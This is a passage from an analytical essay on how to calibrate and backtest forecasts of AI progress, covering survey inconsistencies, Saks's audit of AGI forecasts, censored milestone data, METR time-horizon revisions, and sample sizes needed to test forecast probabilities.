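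Panels in other fields have made a similar mistake for years. *Astral Codex Ten* describes how official forecasters kept predicting that new solar installations would level off, and the United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would stabilise. These examples were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often experts err in this direction.

Surveys about the arrival of advanced AI can't be scored yet, but their answers can be compared with one another. In *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) reports that the median date AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence was about 2061 in a 2018 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2024. When researchers were asked about full automation of labour, which Saks considers arguably the same event, the median was between 60 and 105 years later. Full automation of labour may be a stricter condition, since it suggests that machines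 have replaced people, not only that they could. Still, choosing a logistic curve over a normal one, or the reverse, doesn't move a median by anything close to a century.

### Saks's audit of AGI forecasts

Kacper Saks self-published *The Validation Crisis*, so no journal or publisher had it reviewed. He is an engineer who builds automated trading systems, and he applies that field's tests to well-known AGI forecasts, including those of Cotra, Davidson and METR. He does not forecast a date for AGI himself. He argues that forecasters fit a curve to a period of data, extend it, and report an interval that ignores how many other curves they could have chosen.

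Traders learned about this problem from their own failures. If someone tries 200 worthless strategies, the best will on average look about 2.7 standard deviations better than nothing, just by luck. With ten strategies, the figure is about 1.5. Analysts therefore lower a strategy's Sharpe ratio (its measured return per unit of risk) more when the trader has tried more strategies. Saks wants to widen the intervals of AI forecasts similarly, and calls the result a Deflated Capability Forecast.

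Several of Saks's observations are fair. When Cotra moved her median earlier in 2022, she had set no rule in advance for how new evidence would change her weights. Davidson's takeoff model has about 70 parameters, and its published sensitivity analysis mostly varies them one at a time, although their errors could be correlated. METR enlarged its task suite by a third and found nearly the same doubling time, which Saks accepts as a check on the measurements but not on projections years ahead.

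The correction itself is much harder to defend. It was designed for returns that are independent and come from a stable process, and AI progress meets neither condition. It needs the number of alternatives a forecaster considered, which forecasters rarely disclose and often could not count. It also needs another performance measure to replace the Sharpe ratio. Saks lists all three problems and marks some results as provisional because of them.

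Before calculating anything, Saks predicted that his method would widen the interval of one prominent forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of rapid progress to AGI, by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285, so a ten-year interval would become about 13 years, rather than the 23 or more he had expected. He reports the failed prediction at the start of the book and blames his intuition, maintaining that the method worked correctly.

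Saks deserves credit for registering the prediction and publishing the result, which few of the forecasters he criticises have done. But the failure can't show that the method was right and the intuition wrong. Nobody knows how wide the interval should have been, so the correction may be too small and his original suspicion of the forecast may have been justified. If the factor of 1.285 is right, though, this forecast was much less overconfident than he had thought, at least about the errors his method covers.

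His most useful proposal is a walk-forward test, which is older and simpler than the correction. An analyst reconstructs a forecast using only what was known on the day of publication, then scores it against what has happened since. Pimpale and colleagues had already used the same principle for benchmark scores. An analyst could use the test to grade Cotra's projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithms year by year. The only observation available for testing her threshold distribution is that no training run so far has produced transformative AI.

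## The data that calibration would need

Forecasters could backtest a transform on a large collection of milestones that are easier than full automation of coding, as long as some of them have already been reached. The table lists what such a collection should record.

| What to record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The milestone's wording, fixed in advance | People could otherwise adjust the definition to suit the outcome |
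| The index value as published before the outcome | Forecasters had no other value to use |
| The date of the first crossing, with a range | Test results are noisy, and some models go untested |
| The test conditions | The tasks, software, budget and rules on cheating all affect the score |
| Every milestone that has not arrived | Leaving these out makes milestones look easier than they are |

### Why unreached milestones belong in the data

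If 100 milestones have thresholds that follow the normal curve in the invented example, with a mean of 190 and a standard deviation of 18.1, about 50 of them will have arrived when the index reaches 190. The thresholds of those 50 average 176, with a standard deviation of 11. A forecaster who fits a normal curve to them alone will conclude that an index of 190 is enough for 91% of such milestones, when it is enough for only 50%. If the index rises 15 points a year, the forecaster's median date will also be about a year too early.

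The other half are evidence too, because each of their thresholds must lie above 190. Statisticians call such observations censored. To include them, the forecaster gives each milestone a factor and chooses the curve that makes the product of all the factors largest. The factor is

- f(T) if the milestone arrived at a known index value T,
- F(x₁) − F(x₀) if it arrived somewhere between two readings of the index,
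- 1 − F(x) if it has not arrived and the index now stands at x.

METR's task lengths have a similar problem, because METR averages only the human attempts that succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is reassuring for extending the trend, but a threshold distribution also depends on the index's level. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

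### Why later estimates must not replace the originals

Index values change after publication. Epoch AI refits the ECI and may also revise the two scores that fix its scale. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then corrected it to about 12 hours in March 2026. The new values may describe the models better, but forecasts made before the revisions could not have used them.

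Replacing an index's old values with revised ones can make a forecasting method look much better than it was. On METR's original task suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August 2025, and horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. Extending that trend gives a 12-hour horizon in September 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes and shortened the doubling time to 131 days, which moves the forecast to March 2026. Opus 4.6 reached a 12-hour horizon in February. A backtest on the revised values would therefore show the forecast to be about a month and a half late, but a forecast made from the original values would have been seven months late.

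Even this comparison is not quite fair, because the 12-hour figure comes from the newer suite and both trends include models released after GPT-5. To score the original forecast on its own scale, METR would have had to test Opus 4.6 on the old tasks as well. A good dataset would keep the original values for scoring forecasts, put re-estimates in a separate column, and record the suite version for each value.

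### How many milestones it takes

Suppose a transform gives many milestones a 30% chance each, but 45% of such milestones actually arrive. To detect the error, an observer needs enough milestones to tell the two frequencies apart. The usual standard is a test that wrongly rejects a correct 30% only 5% of the time and has 80% power, meaning that it catches the error four times in five. The number of independent milestones required is approximately

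n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ the true frequency. For 30% and 45%, this gives 77. Larger errors are much easier to detect.

| Stated probability | True frequency | Independent milestones needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 676 |
| 30% | 45% | 77 |
| 30% | 60% | 19 |

AI milestones are far from independent. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post that tests how well the model answers without writing out its reasoning, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had reached the top of only four. A forecaster who had set 98% as the milestone on each benchmark would have seen about six milestones reached with one release.

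If every pair of milestones has a correlation of ρ, then n milestones carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.2 sounds mild. For two milestones with a 30% chance each, it means that the second has a 44% chance if the first arrives and a 24% chance if it doesn't. Yet 80 such milestones carry the information of only 4.8 independent ones, and no number of them can carry more than five, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ.

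A test that ignores the correlation between milestones rejects correct probabilities too often. With 77 milestones, the test rejects a stated probability of 30% as too low if 31 or more arrive. If 30% is correct and the milestones are independent, that happens about 3% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, it happens about 30% of the time, because one fast year can bring many milestones early.

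Spreading the milestones over many years helps more than adding more to each year. If milestones from the same year have a correlation of 0.2 and those from different years are independent, getting as much information as 77 independent milestones would give takes 22 years at ten milestones a year, 17 years at fifty, and 16 years even with an unlimited number.

Forecasters can learn something sooner by recording the index value at which each milestone arrived instead of only whether it arrived. If thresholds scatter around their forecast medians with a standard deviation of 18.1 points, as in the invented example, five independent milestones give an estimate of the average error with a standard error of about eight points, or roughly half a year of progress at 15 points a year. Forecasters who habitually set their medians two years too late would see that clearly, but they still couldn't tell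 whether a stated 30% should have been 45%.

### Dating a crossing

METR's results show how uncertain a crossing date can be, even for a milestone as simple as "a 50% horizon of at least two hours". The table lists the first model in METR's published results to pass each level, on the original suite and on the January 2026 suite. The chances are calculated by treating METR's intervals as bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

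| 50% horizon | First model past it, original suite | Chance its true horizon was that long | First model past it, January 2026 suite | Chance its true horizon was that long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | GPT-5, August 2025 (138 minutes) | 65% | o3, April 2025 (121 minutes) | 51% |
| 3 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (289 minutes) | 83% | GPT-5, August 2025 (214 minutes) | 71% |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (289 minutes) | 65% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (320 minutes) | 81% |
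| 8 hours | Not measured | – | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (12 hours) | 82% |

Changing the task suite moved two of the dates by three or four months. The date of the two-hour crossing on the newer suite is little more reliable than a coin toss. On that suite, o3's horizon was just under two hours with both METR's old and new testing software (116 minutes with one and 119 with the other). The software made a larger difference on the original tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new.

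Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving too few it couldn't do, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

A recorded crossing can also be late because nobody tested the right model. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. Publication also takes time. METR added Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December 2025, about a month after the model's release. Companies also use models internally before releasing them. A dataset should therefore give the range of dates between the last model known to fall short and the first known to pass, and indicate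 whether it includes unreleased models.

These four levels are round numbers chosen after the fact, so they can illustrate the uncertainty but can't test a forecaster. Predictions fixed in advance are scarcer. Pimpale and colleagues predicted when scores on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90%, and that prediction has resolved. Donahue's (2026) prediction for Claude Mythos Preview has no definite outcome, because METR's suite could not measure a 50% horizon that long.

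The post on GPT-6 Astra describes a trend forecast that turned out far too slow. Using data up to April 2026, the forecast's median was that models answering without written reasoning could pass a seven-minute horizon by 2028 and a 30-minute horizon by the end of the decade. By September 2026, the post's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was already in line with a UK AI Security Institute figure of 30 minutes, which was measured only on mathematics. The miss is evidence against the predicted path of this index, but it doesn't help a forecaster judge what a 30-minute horizon makes possible.

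### What the existing collections offer

Epoch AI's benchmark data cover the most models and tests, but a milestone may be a score on a benchmark that is also used to calculate the ECI. The outcome then partly determines the index, so the forecaster has to recalculate the index without that benchmark, using only results available at the time. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI, so a new model can pass a milestone before it has an index value. Developers may also choose to report the tests on which their models did best. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

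Epoch AI has also recorded failures to reach a milestone, which a collection of crossings would leave out. According to its *Our latest work*, in November 2026 it tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Each result is a censored observation because it places the threshold for that standard above the model's index value, at least under the conditions of the test. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes regularly testing AI on a fixed set of real work tasks, which would show when AI first reaches such a milestone.

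Unlike benchmark tables, question archives from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and surveys such as the Forecasting Research Institute's include probabilities people gave before the outcome was known and the criteria for resolving each question. To test a transform on these questions, someone would have to add the index value for each forecast date and calculate the probability the transform would have given. The forecasters' probabilities would then serve as a baseline for judging the transform's accuracy.

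Forecast archives are also censored, because questions with near deadlines resolve first. The resolved questions are mostly about the next benchmark score, while questions about general intelligence stay open for years. In a January 2026 review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI found that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on real-world effects. Good calibration on benchmark questions may therefore not carry over to the milestones people care about most.

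METR's tasks have the clearest link to full automation of coding, but the suite has too few of the long tasks that forecasters need. Only five of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite take people 16 hours or longer. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, five have measured human times and the other 26 have estimates. The number with measured times fell from six to five when METR enlarged the suite.

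Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample. According to METR, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The bias would matter most if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are and the trend itself could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened and asked METR for the data.

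METR's November 2026 update should ease the shortage of long tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports time horizons of about a working week for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. But horizons measured on the new tasks form a separate series. Unless METR tests enough older models on the new tasks, forecasters won't know how much of any change in horizons comes from the change in tasks.

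Software milestones are also weak evidence about other kinds of work. METR found that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) cover far more occupations. Workers in their study gave over 17,000 evaluations of how AI did on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their jobs, and the results showed little evidence that AI capability surges on small groups of tasks. This is the broadest of these collections, but testing the same generation of models on many tasks still provides only a few independent observations of AI progress.

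### Measurements of uplift and research automation

Coding has not yet been fully automated, so there is no crossing date to calibrate against. The most relevant data would be repeated measurements of how much AI helps with coding in the meantime, but controlled studies have produced very few. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI slowed experienced developers by 19% in an early-2025 METR trial, an uplift of about 0.84. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a longer replication, and METR's later estimates of uplift were between 1.04 and 1.2.

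The AI Futures Project's formula doesn't work with the first of these numbers, because that number makes uplift minus 1 negative, and repeatedly doubling a negative value never makes it positive. Two later studies with the same design could at least provide a growth rate.

Such studies are getting harder to run, because people dislike working without AI. In a survey reported by OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents for three months. A trial would have to pay such researchers a lot to work without the agents, and those who agreed might be the ones who benefit least from them.

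Internal records avoid the need for a control group. OpenAI's figures for agent success on research tasks now form a series, although Naam notes that the company updated its methods between its September and November reports. Google DeepMind has published a similar chart for a single period. If both companies ran old and new methods side by side for a few months, outsiders could join the series together.

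One milestone has a definition fixed in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research. Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

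The measurement is too imprecise to settle the date. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty is lognormal, there is about a 40% chance that the rate has at least doubled. Anthropic's policy also uses a different baseline and counts progress that the company only expects, so 40% isn't the chance that it has crossed its threshold.

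The cause is also disputed. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the present acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't settle the question for outsiders, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A careful dataset would record a probability that this milestone was reached in 2026.

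Researchers have proposed more systematic tracking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, 2026) recommends that companies and outside organisations, with government support, start tracking a set of metrics. A summary of the same title says there are 14 metrics in four categories and argues that benchmarks don't measure how much work companies actually automate. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement).

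Epoch AI's list could supply more than 60 milestones of the form "this task reaches 5". The ratings are subjective, so the raters would need written examples for each level and should not know the forecasts. With a correlation of 0.2, 60 tasks would still provide less information than five independent milestones. They would be most useful for showing which parts of the job are automated last, since full automation depends on those.

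METR's "expenditure horizon", a more objective measure, is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve equal improvements. Below that budget, the AI achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its first use, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had made 82 recorded improvements since the contest began in May 2024. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure gives partial credit and puts people and AI on one scale, but the cost of the human work is very uncertain and the results come from a single contest.

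### What money can buy

Measuring human times better would mostly take money. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically gets about four attempts per task. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the training contest, four attempts at each of the 26 long tasks without measured times would cost at least $125,000. Four attempts at a task that takes a month of working time would cost nearly $100,000, and doing the same for 30 such tasks would cost about $3 million. Failed attempts would add to the cost. A contributor to the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that only very good programmers can finish tasks much longer than eight hours, so suitable people also become harder to find.

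Funders could also pay for uplift trials, tests of more models under several sets of conditions, and an archive that saves every index on the day it is published. Building the tasks takes longer. METR was already working on longer tasks in November 2025 and published its update a year later, by which time models had advanced by several doublings.

Some of the missing data can no longer be collected. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the January 2026 suite, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A company could prevent further losses by giving evaluators lasting access to old models. But nobody can now measure how much those models helped programmers who had never used AI, because few such programmers are left.

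More independent outcomes and the first arrival of full automation can come only with time. New indices start with no outcomes. OpenAI recently published the history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, and proposed it as a common measure for the industry. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity values.

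Published perplexity values hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training made the models much more capable. A threshold distribution on perplexity alone would have given almost no chance of reaching any milestone in those years. Perplexity has begun to improve quickly again since GPT-5.3, so forecasters who write down their thresholds now could have some outcomes to score within a few releases.
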